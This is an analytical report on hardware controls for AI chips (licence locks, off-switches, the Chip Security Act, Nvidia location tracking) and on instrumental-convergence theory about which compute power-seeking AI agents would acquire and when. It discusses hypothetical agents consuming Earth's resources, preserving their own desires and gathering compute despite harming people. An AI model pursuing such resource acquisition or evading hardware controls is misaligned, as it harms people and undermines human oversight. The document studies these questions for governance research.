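CNAS wrote in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed to lock them to one owner or use. But the commercial versions were not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years. It suggested starting with firmware licences on exports to risky destinations, then adding tamper-evident seals that inspectors could check, and only later relying on chips that resist tampering by themselves.

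Physical security is also the main open problem for the later proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that chips may need protection against attackers with a state's resources, and that chip owners need assurance that the checks won't leak trade secrets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking authorisation separately, so that the lock doesn't depend on a single part. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect it to take years and early versions to be less secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still calls flexible guarantees "conceptual" and recommends working on offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

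### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to these ideas is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It mainly aims to find out where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

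Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or regular audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspectors who come at predictable times will miss things, which seems right. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

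The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster had nothing in writing.

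In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law but had a good chance of passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the version then heading for a vote still didn't appear to require a lock.

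Nvidia has announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where GPUs are. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia offers attestation through the software on its two newest generations of GPU. When Nvidia first described the software, it said the tool could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU works.

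Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, since customers can rent it from another country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a separate rule on 16 November to stop Chinese AI developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. As with the mining limits, the government cares about who uses the chip, and location is only a rough guide to that.

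### Exclusive without being goal-specific

A lock can make a chip look highly specific by the economists' measure. Suppose a GPU is worth $20,000 to its owner, and another company with a licence would pay $18,000 for it. Its specificity is then 0.1. If no other company could get a licence, the GPU might sell for only the $200 its materials are worth, and its specificity would be 0.99.

A licence lock limits who can use a GPU, but it doesn't make the chip goal-specific, because the circuits are unchanged and can still serve the same range of goals. A fraudster with a licence could use the GPU, while a hospital without one could not. An agent could therefore lock its hardware to keep rivals from using it and still change its mind later about what the hardware was for.

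Even a chip locked to certain kinds of calculation could still be used by people with very different aims. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a current licence could still run AI models that authorities had approved as safe. A GPU restricted to one approved model would be rather like Taalas's card, only slower. Whoever controls the rules could also restore the GPU's other uses with a signed update, which isn't possible on the card.

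A locked GPU can therefore pass the transfer test from the beginning of the report when it is sold but fail when it is stolen. It passes if the new holder also gets the key or the right to a licence, and fails if they get only the chip. If the organisation that issues licences shuts down, even the person who paid for the chip may be unable to use it.

An expiring licence also divides control between the owner, who pays for the chip and its electricity, and the issuer, who decides whether it runs. The owner depends on the issuer in the way Williamson described a buyer depending on a specialised supplier, and the issuer can exploit this to demand new terms after the sale. Buyers may pay less for a chip that somebody else can disable, or avoid it. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off-switch (Schneier, 2025,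 *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

In *no backdoors no kill switches no spyware*, Nvidia says its chips contain none of these and compares a built-in off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia has sales to protect, but its worry about who would control the switch is reasonable. Petrie and colleagues would reduce the risk by requiring several governments to approve any rule, or by guaranteeing that some uses always remain available. They also describe rules that owners impose on their own chips for a fixed period and can't cancel early.

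### Why a chip can't check its user's goal

Mechanisms inside a chip can distinguish some workloads fairly easily. Mining repeats one function billions of times, and training changes a model's weights while inference leaves them alone. But the user's goal may not affect the calculation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for security flaws. The owner may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the guarantee processor cannot detect which, because that depends on what happens after the results leave the chip.

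Better monitoring wouldn't solve this, because a rule based only on the program and its data must give the same result whenever both are the same. If a security engineer and a thief run the same search on the same system, the rule must allow both or block both. If 99 searches in 100 are for repairs, blocking them all prevents one attack and 99 repairs. That might be worth it if the attack were terrible enough, but the chip would still be restricting the task, whatever the user's goal.

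Sometimes the data a chip processes contains clues about the user's purpose. A person might tell a language model why they want a piece of code, and a safeguard could respond to that. But people can lie about their reasons or leave them out, and the chip has no way to verify what they say.

Information from outside the chip can help more. Petrie and colleagues mention inspections, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers as ways to distinguish military from civilian use. An authority could use such evidence to decide who gets a licence, but it would be judging the applicant's likely goals in advance. An owner whose plans changed after getting a licence could keep using the chip until the licence expired.

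When the user is an AI system, its training leaves records that a chip could verify. Petrie and colleagues think it may be possible to prove that developers trained a model in a particular way to follow a specific set of written principles. That would be closer to checking a goal than anything else they propose. But they say that how to do this is an open problem, and that models may not have precisely defined goals. Training records would also show only what the developers were aiming for, and the model might have learned something else.

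## Do different final goals call for the same computing power?

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth and build supercomputers to search for a proof more efficiently. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) retell the example from a standard AI textbook.

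Even a machine with a harmless goal might want an enormous amount of compute. But an agent that wanted paperclips might have no use for a circuit that only searched for proofs.

### Resources, efficiency and better thinking

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, wrote in 2008 that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and that having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. An agent can make computers out of them, and it has to calculate to use them well.

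Omohundro had also argued in 2007 that self-improving systems would all divide resources among their parts by the same rule. Each part should get more until a little extra would do no more good there than anywhere else. Suppose a paperclip maker's next kilowatt would add three paperclips a day if used for planning, or five if used for its presses. It should keep giving power to the presses until the two gains are equal. An agent that wanted digits of pi could follow the same rule and use nearly all its electricity for calculation. Even if every agent followed the rule, they wouldn't all want the same hardware.

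Bostrom discusses thinking, technology and resources separately. Better reasoning makes an agent more likely to choose well, and more computing power would let a superintelligent agent run faster and for longer. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use computers elsewhere to work out how best to use the planet's resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

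Bostrom also describes when these reasons fail. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. His example of an animal that gives up brainpower is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Even an agent with no serious rivals might not develop a technology if it had no use for it, or if the benefit didn't justify the resources and effort needed, including those for learning to use the technology and combining it with what the agent already has.

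These qualifications apply to specialised chips. A faster circuit for calculating pi is better technology in a sense, but the paperclip maker has no reason to develop it. It also has no reason to spend a year designing a chip that would save it a week of calculation.

Arbital argues for convergence by imagining a visitor to a distant planet who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor could guess that intelligent beings had built them, even without knowing the builders' goals, because the best way to transport energy is probably much the same for making diamonds as for making paperclips. The comparison works less well for chips. Electricity is the same whatever it is used for, so its purpose has little effect on the cable, but the best circuit for a calculation depends on the calculation. The visitor could learn much more about the builders' goals from a circuit designed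 to compute pi than from a programmable processor, which would reveal very little.

Arbital lists "acquiring computing resources for thought" as a convergent strategy, but only for an agent that understands it is a program that achieves more when it runs on more hardware, or has at least learned from experience that extra hardware helps. Without that knowledge, an agent might collect steel and electricity but never consider buying a computer for itself.

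### A model of an agent gathering resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to put part of this argument on a mathematical footing with a deliberately simple model. The universe has n separate regions, each in some state. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, which it scores by adding up one number for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same for every possible state, the agent is indifferent to that region.

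The agent also has a pool of resources. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent divides its resources among the regions and may keep some back.
2. It takes an action in each region. The resources it has sent there determine which actions are available.
3. Each action can change the state of its region, and it returns some set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set the agent sent.
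4. The returned resources join whatever the agent kept back, and this becomes the pool for the next step.

The agent chooses the plan with the highest final score among all the plans its resources allow.

The theorems are mostly about regions the agent is indifferent to. They use a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that uses nothing up and at some point brings in something new. The paper's informal example is making solar panels, which takes energy but later gives it back. The formal definition is stricter and requires every step to return everything it used.

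By the first theorem, if a cheap lunch needs only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves unused, at least one best plan takes new resources from the region. The result is weak because another equally good plan may leave the region alone.

For the second theorem, let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from this region. The third theorem extends this result to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δ, the conclusion holds as long as the better plan scores more than u + Δ.

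Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips with what it has, or 130 if it also takes energy from a nearby meadow. If the agent doesn't care about the meadow, it will take the energy. If the difference between the best and worst possible meadow is worth 20 paperclips to it, it will still take the energy, because it gains 30 paperclips and loses at most the equivalent of 20. If the difference is worth 40 paperclips, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

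### Where the model assumes transfer

The paper illustrates the theorems with a toy universe in which resources are perfectly transferable. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care about some regions more than others. It can destroy any bit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to flip a bit in any region. If the agent doesn't care about one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it destroys every bit in that region, or all but one, because energy from one region works equally well in all the others.

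The general model doesn't go this far. The agent can send anything in its pool to any region, but a resource might not make any useful action possible there. The second theorem therefore requires the cheap lunch to supply the particular resources that the better plan needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thus assume that what the agent takes will be useful for what it wants, and don't prove that this is true of resources in general.

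Suppose a region contains a warehouse of Bitcoin-mining chips, and the agent wants to know how proteins fold. If it can take the chips without spending any resources, the first theorem still applies, and at least one of its best plans involves taking them. But if it can't use, sell or recycle them, they don't improve its score, and another of its best plans involves leaving them in the warehouse. Without transfer, the model implies only that taking the chips wouldn't lower the agent's score.

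The second theorem applies again if even a little of the chips' value transfers. If the agent can sell the chips for scrap and use the money to do slightly better, every best plan takes them. It makes no difference whether the chips lose 10 per cent of their value on transfer or 98 per cent, because the theorem depends only on whether the score rises, and a cheap lunch has no lasting cost. A real agent would have to pay for lorries and lose some time, so the remaining 2 per cent might not be worth collecting.

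The model supports fewer conclusions about making chips than about collecting materials. A factory uses up silicon and energy, so turning them into a chip isn't a "cheap lunch" under the formal definition. The agent may well make chips as part of its plan for the other regions, but then its choice of chip depends on what it wants there.

The model also doesn't show why an agent would want compute for thinking. Its agent always finds the best plan, however difficult the search, so a faster computer couldn't improve its decisions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquired certain resources, but they call solutions like this "somewhat ad hoc". They suggest that an incentive to get more computing power might appear in a later model whose agents have limited ability to calculate. Their theorems therefore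 support Omohundro's claim about matter and energy better than his claim about compute.

### Three uses of compute

An agent can use compute for its own thinking, such as learning, predicting and planning. It can also use compute to enlarge its means, for example by designing a power station, controlling a mine or doing calculations for paying customers. These uses are instrumental, so agents with different final goals can have both in common. Some agents also have a third use for compute, because calculation is itself their final goal.

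The table compares what four agents would calculate if each wanted as much as possible of one thing: paperclips, digits of pi, mathematical proofs, or simulated minds living good lives.

| Agent wants | Its own thinking | Work that enlarges its means | Calculation that is itself the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Prediction and planning, with a lot of engineering | Designing and running mines, power stations and steelworks | None |
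| Digits of pi | Prediction and planning, with some mathematics | Designing and running power stations and chip factories | Arithmetic on enormously long numbers |
| Proofs | Prediction and planning, with a lot of mathematics | Much the same as for pi | Finding and checking chains of logical steps |
| Simulated minds | Prediction and planning, with some psychology | Much the same as for pi | Running the minds |

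Their hardware would be most similar in the second use. All four need electricity, materials and machines, and calculating whether a roof will hold is the same task for a paperclip factory as for a data centre. Even hardware specialised for one task could serve all four agents despite their different goals. For example, an accelerator that simulated molecules in new materials would help the paperclip maker find better steel and help the others find better insulators for their chips. The agents might want different numbers of these accelerators, since the paperclip maker has more use for steel.

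Agents with different final goals should be able to run their own minds on much the same hardware, provided that they use programmable chips. A GPU that runs a neural network trained on metallurgy can also run one trained on logic. Bostrom points out that the cognitive abilities an agent needs depend on its goals and its situation, but on a GPU most of that difference would be in the software. Hardware would be much less interchangeable if an agent ran its mind on a chip with the model hardwired into it. If the model's weights also contained the agent's goal, another agent might want the chip only as scrap.

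Different goals could also require different amounts of thinking. The paperclip maker might have to keep dealing with new mines and broken machines. The pi agent could perhaps manage with a fairly simple mind once it had a reliable machine and a secure electricity supply.

The agents' hardware would differ most in the third use. Fast methods of calculating pi spend much of their time multiplying very long whole numbers, and moving those numbers in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. The pi agent would therefore want a lot of memory, as well as circuits for exact arithmetic on such numbers. Other agents could use the memory for almost anything but would have much less use for the circuits.

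The hardware the proof agent needs depends on which proofs count towards its goal. If any proof counts, the agent could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever, using a very simple circuit that no other agent would want. If only proofs of difficult conjectures count, it has to judge which of countless possible steps are promising. It could use a neural network to suggest steps and a CPU to check them, and the other three agents might use the same hardware for thinking. Minsky's machine is slightly different because its goal is one particular proof, so it needs search hardware only until it has a proof that it trusts.

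If the simulated minds resemble today's AI models, the agent can run them on the same chips as its own mind. If they are detailed simulations of human brains, the best chip might have a little memory beside each simulated neuron and be poor at everything else. But other agents might still want such a chip, even if it could run only one mind, because that mind could do many kinds of work, as a hardwired language model can.

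The match between two agents' hardware therefore depends on how much of it does the third kind of work. Let f be the share of an agent's hardware, by value, that carries out calculations wanted for their own sake. Suppose this part loses a share a of its value when another agent takes it over, and the rest loses a share b. The new owner then gets this share of the original value:

(1 − f)(1 − b) + f(1 − a)

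If b is 0.1, the paperclip maker's hardware keeps 90 per cent of its value, because f is zero. The pi agent's hardware keeps only 13.5 per cent if nine-tenths of its money went into circuits that lose 95 per cent of their value, but 81.5 per cent if only a tenth did. These invented numbers show that a peculiar final goal doesn't by itself make an agent's hardware peculiar. They don't show when an agent would raise f from 0.1 to 0.9.

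### More compute than what?

Several philosophers doubt that agents with different goals would seek the same resources. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would make many goals easier to achieve, and the second is that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses his own case to show that the second doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to make it.

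Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the first claim as well. An action is supposed to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? Comparing it with doing nothing sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a university will give an applicant a job unless he pesters it. He promotes his goal by doing nothing, yet doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing. Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if

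P(G given A) > P(G given B)

For almost any goal, gathering an extreme amount of resources rather than none makes success more likely. But agents will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather an extreme amount rather than a moderate amount. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

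One reply, suggested by Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips, is that spare resources can nearly always make success a little more certain. But the gain soon becomes tiny. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The tenth check then raises the probability of success by about one part in 100 billion, so almost any drawback would outweigh it. Sharadin thinks that reasons of this kind, if they exist, are probably very weak.

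A better reply is that some goals have no upper limit. The agents in the table can always use more compute, or more of something that compute helps them get. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a good reason to expect most goals to be like this.

His paper is about physical resources in general, so its argument applies to the amount of compute an agent would want just as it does to energy or steel. The argument is stronger for the kind of compute, because choosing a chip always means choosing it over another. Nearly every agent has a reason to want some chips rather than none. In the table, three agents have a reason to want GPUs rather than pi circuits, and the fourth may have the opposite preference for most of its hardware. Arbital accepts a similar point about comparisons: a $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but that isn't a reason to buy it when another seller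 offers one for $400.

### What counts as most goals?

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, who values each complete way the world could turn out at random, independently of the others. He proves that, for any two actions, she is then as likely to prefer one as the other.

This holds even if one of the actions is to accept a free rack of GPUs, which may seem odd. The reason is that a world in which Sia has accepted the GPUs counts as different from one in which she hasn't, even if they are otherwise identical, and the two have independent values. She might dislike having the GPUs. Gallow defends this set-up by arguing that real agents can care about what they do as well as what they achieve. An agent that loves calculating pi might prefer not to take a break, even to get more resources.

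When a decision has more than two options or more than one stage, random desires do make some choices more likely than others. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, or that give her more choices later. For example, if she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and she is equally likely to like any of the five best, the chance that she takes today's prize is only one in five. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking.

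Gallow doesn't discuss chips, but the bias towards having more choices later seems to favour programmable ones. A programmable chip could do any of a thousand jobs next year, while a pi circuit at the same price could do only one. This gives an observer who knows nothing about Sia's desires some reason to expect her to buy the programmable chip. The reason is modest because, as Gallow stresses, a choice can be more likely than its rivals without being likely. The bias against leaving things to chance may also make Sia slightly less likely to buy compute for thinking, since she can't easily predict what she will decide once she is cleverer.

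The main weakness of this method is that random desires have no pattern. Knowing how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much she values a world with a million and one. Hardly any of her possible desires would amount to wanting more of something, and those are the desires for which extra resources are most useful. The computer programs by which Arbital counts goals have at most 1,000 bits, which is too few to list a separate value for every possible world, so they have to use simple patterns, such as counting paperclips.

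The disagreement is therefore partly about what "most goals" means. Arbital's method seems closer to how people describe goals, but it relies on intuition rather than calculation to determine whether 90 per cent of the programs favour a strategy. Engineers won't choose an AI system's goals by either method. Gallow concludes that predicting what such systems will do requires empirical work on which desires they are likely to have, and the same is true of predicting which chips they will buy.

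### Options in every direction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence and is the only one of these critics to mention compute. He wanted a more general result than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, which depends on particular assumptions about regions and resources. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can give the possible outcomes a wider range of probabilities.

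If a new position lets an agent do everything it could do before, and also shift the probabilities of outcomes a little further in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, because it can make a better outcome slightly more likely and a worse one slightly less likely. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource, "like money, energy, or compute", might expand an agent's options in this way. He admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", because real resources may not help with every possible end.

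Free programmable chips come close to this ideal, at least if better calculation would help with every outcome. A free circuit that only computes pi expands an agent's options in far fewer directions. If storage is free, no agent would be worse off for having the circuit, but most would gain nothing. Tarsney proves that if indifferent agents choose at random, an agent with unknown goals is still more likely than not to choose this narrower kind of expansion.

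Gallow had objected that results like these are nearly true by definition, because a free ability can't do any harm. Free compute is then valuable in the same sense as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his theorems also cover the risks agents will take to gain options. Every agent with preferences will accept some small risk if its options expand in every direction, but may or may not if they expand in only a few. Programmable chips would expand options in every direction, and pi circuits in only a few.

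The agent may have to choose between the programmable chips and the pi circuit. The chips can do many more things, but the circuit can produce more digits of pi by a given date, so neither option includes everything the other can do. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can both rank every such pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

His proof uses an example with four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should choose A, which succeeds every time, while B succeeds five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a chance of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for A. An observer who doesn't know which type of agent it is can't tell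 which option the agent will consider more powerful.

Of all the objections, this one bears most directly on compute. It only slightly weakens the prediction that most agents would want more general computing capacity if it were cheap enough. But it undermines any prediction about which of two different chips an unknown agent would choose for the same money.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. An agent can make an ordinary purchase of GPUs without giving up much else, so this matters far more for Minsky's machine, which would have to be almost completely unconcerned about what happens to everyone on Earth. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, though, a little concern might not stop the machine if it valued what it expected to gain from the extra computers more than the people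 it would harm.

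## When would an agent build hardware that serves only its own goal?

An agent that wants digits of pi can spend this year's money on circuits that only calculate pi, or on programmable chips, power stations and factories that will let it build far more of those circuits later. If it only ever bought pi circuits it would stay small, but at some point it has to spend on calculating pi instead of expanding. Economists studied a similar choice in the mid-twentieth century, when they asked how a planner should build up an economy if all that counted was what it had at the end of the plan.

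### Turnpike theorems

In 1937 von Neumann described an economy in which producers make every good from other goods, as when steel goes into machines and machines make steel. He proved that, under certain conditions, such an economy has a maximum rate at which all its stocks can grow together, and a mix of goods that achieves it.

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow used this mix in their 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. Their planner starts with some stock of goods and wants the largest possible stock at a fixed later date, in proportions chosen beforehand. Suppose the planner wants mostly glass. If the date is far enough away, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix, stay close to it most of the time and shift towards glass only near the end. The economists compared the mix to a turnpike, an American toll road. *Optimal Growth* explains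 that a turnpike rarely runs exactly from where drivers are to where they want to go, but on a long journey they should still get on it early and leave it late.

Roy Radner's proof of 1961 shows why. Value all the goods at the prices that go with the fastest-growing mix, and let α be the factor by which that mix grows each year. No other mix gains value faster, and one that differs from it by more than a certain amount grows by at most δα, where δ is less than 1. A plan that lasts T years and spends τ of them away from the turnpike therefore ends with at most δ^τ × α^T times its starting value. The planner could instead throw away surplus goods to reach the right mix at once, grow at full speed throughout, and end with a fixed fraction c of α^T times the starting value in the goods it wants. The best plan must do at least as well as that, so

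δ^τ ≥ c

If an agent loses 10 per cent for each year off the turnpike (δ = 0.9) and 70 per cent by getting on and off it (c = 0.3), then under the best plan it is off the turnpike for at most 11 years, whether the plan lasts 20 years or 200.

Khan and Piazza (2012), in *Turnpike theory*, distinguish this result about finite plans from later results about plans that never end. The finite result better fits an agent that wants as much of something as possible by a certain date. But it assumes fixed technology, whereas chips improve every year, so the fastest-growing mix keeps changing. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, studied how much of the theory still holds if production possibilities vary over time. He found that, under suitable conditions, the prices associated with efficient plans still converge towards a single set.

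A planner's goal affects only the last part of a long plan. A planner who wanted steel and one who wanted glass would take nearly the same steps for most of it.

### A single switch

The model below is the report's own. It has only one kind of general capital, so it illustrates the turnpike idea but doesn't apply the theorem.

1. An agent has general compute, meaning programmable chips and everything needed to make and run more of them. While the agent reinvests all of it, the stock grows at rate g, so that one unit becomes e^(gt) units after t years.
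2. At a date of its choosing, the agent turns the whole stock into goal-specific hardware.
3. This hardware is s times as productive for the agent's goal as general compute would be, but it can't be used for growth.
4. Everything ends at date T, and the agent wants the largest possible total output by then.

If the agent switches at date t, its total output is

e^(gt) × s × (T − t)

While the agent waits, its stock of compute grows at a proportional rate of g per year, and its remaining time shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(T − t) per year. The best time to switch is when these rates are equal, at T − t = 1/g. If compute doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the agent should switch about 1.4 years before the end. The table shows the results for an agent that starts with one unit and has 20 years.

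| Switch at | Hardware by then | Years left | Total output, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 10,240 |
| Year 15 | 32,768 | 5 | 163,840 |
| Year 18 | 262,144 | 2 | 524,288 |
| Year 18.6 | about 386,000 | 1.4 | about 557,000 |
| Year 19 | 524,288 | 1 | 524,288 |

An agent that switches from growing to producing halfway through gets less than 2 per cent of the best result. Converting gradually doesn't help, because the agent faces the same choice between growing and producing for each unit of compute.

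The productivity factor s multiplies every row equally, so it doesn't affect the best date to switch. The goal doesn't affect it either. A proof agent and a pi agent with the same growth rate and end date would switch at the same time, even if one had circuits a thousand times better than a GPU and the other had circuits only twice as good.

The best time to switch to specialised hardware depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubles every ten years, the agent should switch 14 years before the end of its plan. If compute grows by only 3 per cent a year, about the rate of an ordinary economy, the agent should switch 34 years before the end, so an agent with a 20-year plan should convert everything immediately. The prediction that agents will keep general-purpose hardware until late therefore assumes that they can grow quickly.

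Astronomers reached the same 1/g rule in the 1990s from a different problem. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* considers scientists with a fixed budget and one long calculation, when the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They can buy a computer now, or wait and buy a faster one. If the calculation would take τ years on today's machine, waiting t years means finishing after t + τe^(−gt) years. The best time to start is when the calculation would take 1/g years, or 26 months, on the machine they could then buy. If it would take ten years today, they should wait 3.3 years, and they will finish 5.5 years from now.

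*Computational Asteroseismology* describes a research group that checked its home-built computer cluster against this limit. Its calculations took less than 26 months, so the group was better off starting right away than if it had first "spent a year at the beach". The group could rely on others to improve chips while it waited, but the agent in the model has to produce the growth itself. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same threshold as 2.17 years, notes that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If growth had already stopped, an agent that kept waiting for it would lose output and gain nothing.

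### Growth without an end date

Suppose the agent can go on producing forever but discounts future output at a rate p. If it switches at date t, the value today of everything it will produce is

(s/p) × e^((g − p)t)

If p is greater than g, the plan's value falls as t rises, so the agent should convert at once. If p is less than g, the value keeps rising. With yearly doubling and a discount rate of 5 per cent, each year of delay makes the plan 1.9 times as good. The agent has the same reason to wait another year at every date, so it never converts and never produces anything, which is the worst result by its own standard.

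In this model, waiting another year to switch is always better, so the agent has no best plan to choose. This is a defect of the model, which lets a stock double forever when no physical stock can, so it gives no reason to expect endless hoarding.

Bostrom points out that the speed of light limits how fast an agent can gather resources. Even if it spread in all directions, the volume it had reached would grow roughly with the cube of the time elapsed. If its resources grow as t³, their growth rate is 3/t, which falls over time. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent should then switch to goal-specific hardware after 300 years, when growth has also fallen to 1 per cent. An agent that doesn't discount at all but has an end date should switch three-quarters of the way through, so it may use such hardware for the last quarter of its time rather than just the last year or two.

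Bostrom also argues that discounting wouldn't make such an agent stop expanding. Discounting shrinks the present value of the resources that a probe sent in the distant future would collect to almost nothing, but it does the same to the value of the resources needed to send it. This is compatible with an early switch, because in the model the agent must put its whole stock into either growth or output. If one probe can start a new colony, the agent can keep expanding with a tiny share of its resources and convert the rest to output.

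Bostrom expects an agent's growth to slow and eventually stop, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will carry the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach. An agent that had kept its hardware general only to grow would then have no reason to delay building hardware that serves only its own goal.

### Steady output, slow conversion and better methods

Each extra digit of pi might matter less to the agent than the one before. If the agent still cares only about the final total, this doesn't change the date, because the plan that produces the most digits is still the best.

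It does matter if the agent wants good results all the time, as someone does who needs a weather forecast every day. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in performance, but it had to rise exponentially for performance to rise in a straight line. Suppose, then, that each doubling of hardware adds one point to the quality of a daily forecast, starting from zero points with the agent's first unit of general compute. With yearly doubling and 20 years, the total is

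(20 − t) × (t + log₂ s)

If s is 1, the best date to switch is year 10, not year 18.6. If specialised circuits are 64 times as productive (six doublings), the best date is year 7. The quality of the circuits now affects the date, because a large one-off gain replaces several years of growth. In practice the agent would do even better by using part of its hardware to make some forecasts from the start.

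Conversion also takes time. Suppose it takes c years, during which the hardware neither grows nor produces anything. The agent must then start c years earlier. It also has the alternative of letting its programmable chips grow for those c years and then using them for the goal as they are. Converting is better only if

s > e^(gc)

With yearly doubling, a conversion that took two months, the time Taalas needs to customise the last two metal layers of its chips, would be worthwhile if it made the hardware more than 1.12 times as productive. The threshold would be 2.4 times for a conversion that took fifteen months, as Google's first TPU did to develop, and 8 times for one that took three years, as Etched did to deliver its first rack. The agent can lower these thresholds by designing its circuits while it is still growing, since the design work needs only a small part of its compute.

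A third complication is that somebody may find a better method just after the agent has fixed the old one in silicon. Let h be the yearly rate at which this happens, and assume that goal-specific hardware is worthless afterwards, while programmable chips carry on as before. The best time to switch is then

(1/h) × ln(1 + h/g)

years before the end. If methods last two years on average (h = 0.5), and compute doubles yearly, this comes to 1.1 years. The specialised circuits have to be only about 1.3 times as productive as general ones to be worth building, compared with 2.7 times under the earlier flexibility rule for a task of the same average length. Flexibility has little value to an agent that is about to finish. If the agent converted ten years before the end, it would probably lose the use of its circuits long before it was done.

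### Specialised chips that help with growth

The model has so far assumed that specialised hardware does not contribute to growth, but an accelerator that designs better chips or simulates new materials would. Suppose such accelerators cut the doubling time from a year to nine months. After ten years, the agent would have ten times as much hardware as it would without them. It should therefore build them early, and so should an agent with a completely different goal, because faster growth increases the means available for either goal. Similarly, in a turnpike theorem, the fastest-growing mix consists of particular goods in particular proportions, and those goods need not be versatile.

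The same circuit might sometimes serve both growth and the final goal. If circuits for checking proofs also found errors in chip designs, the proof agent would have a reason to build many of them from the start. An observer who saw them couldn't tell whether the agent wanted proofs for their own sake or only working chips.

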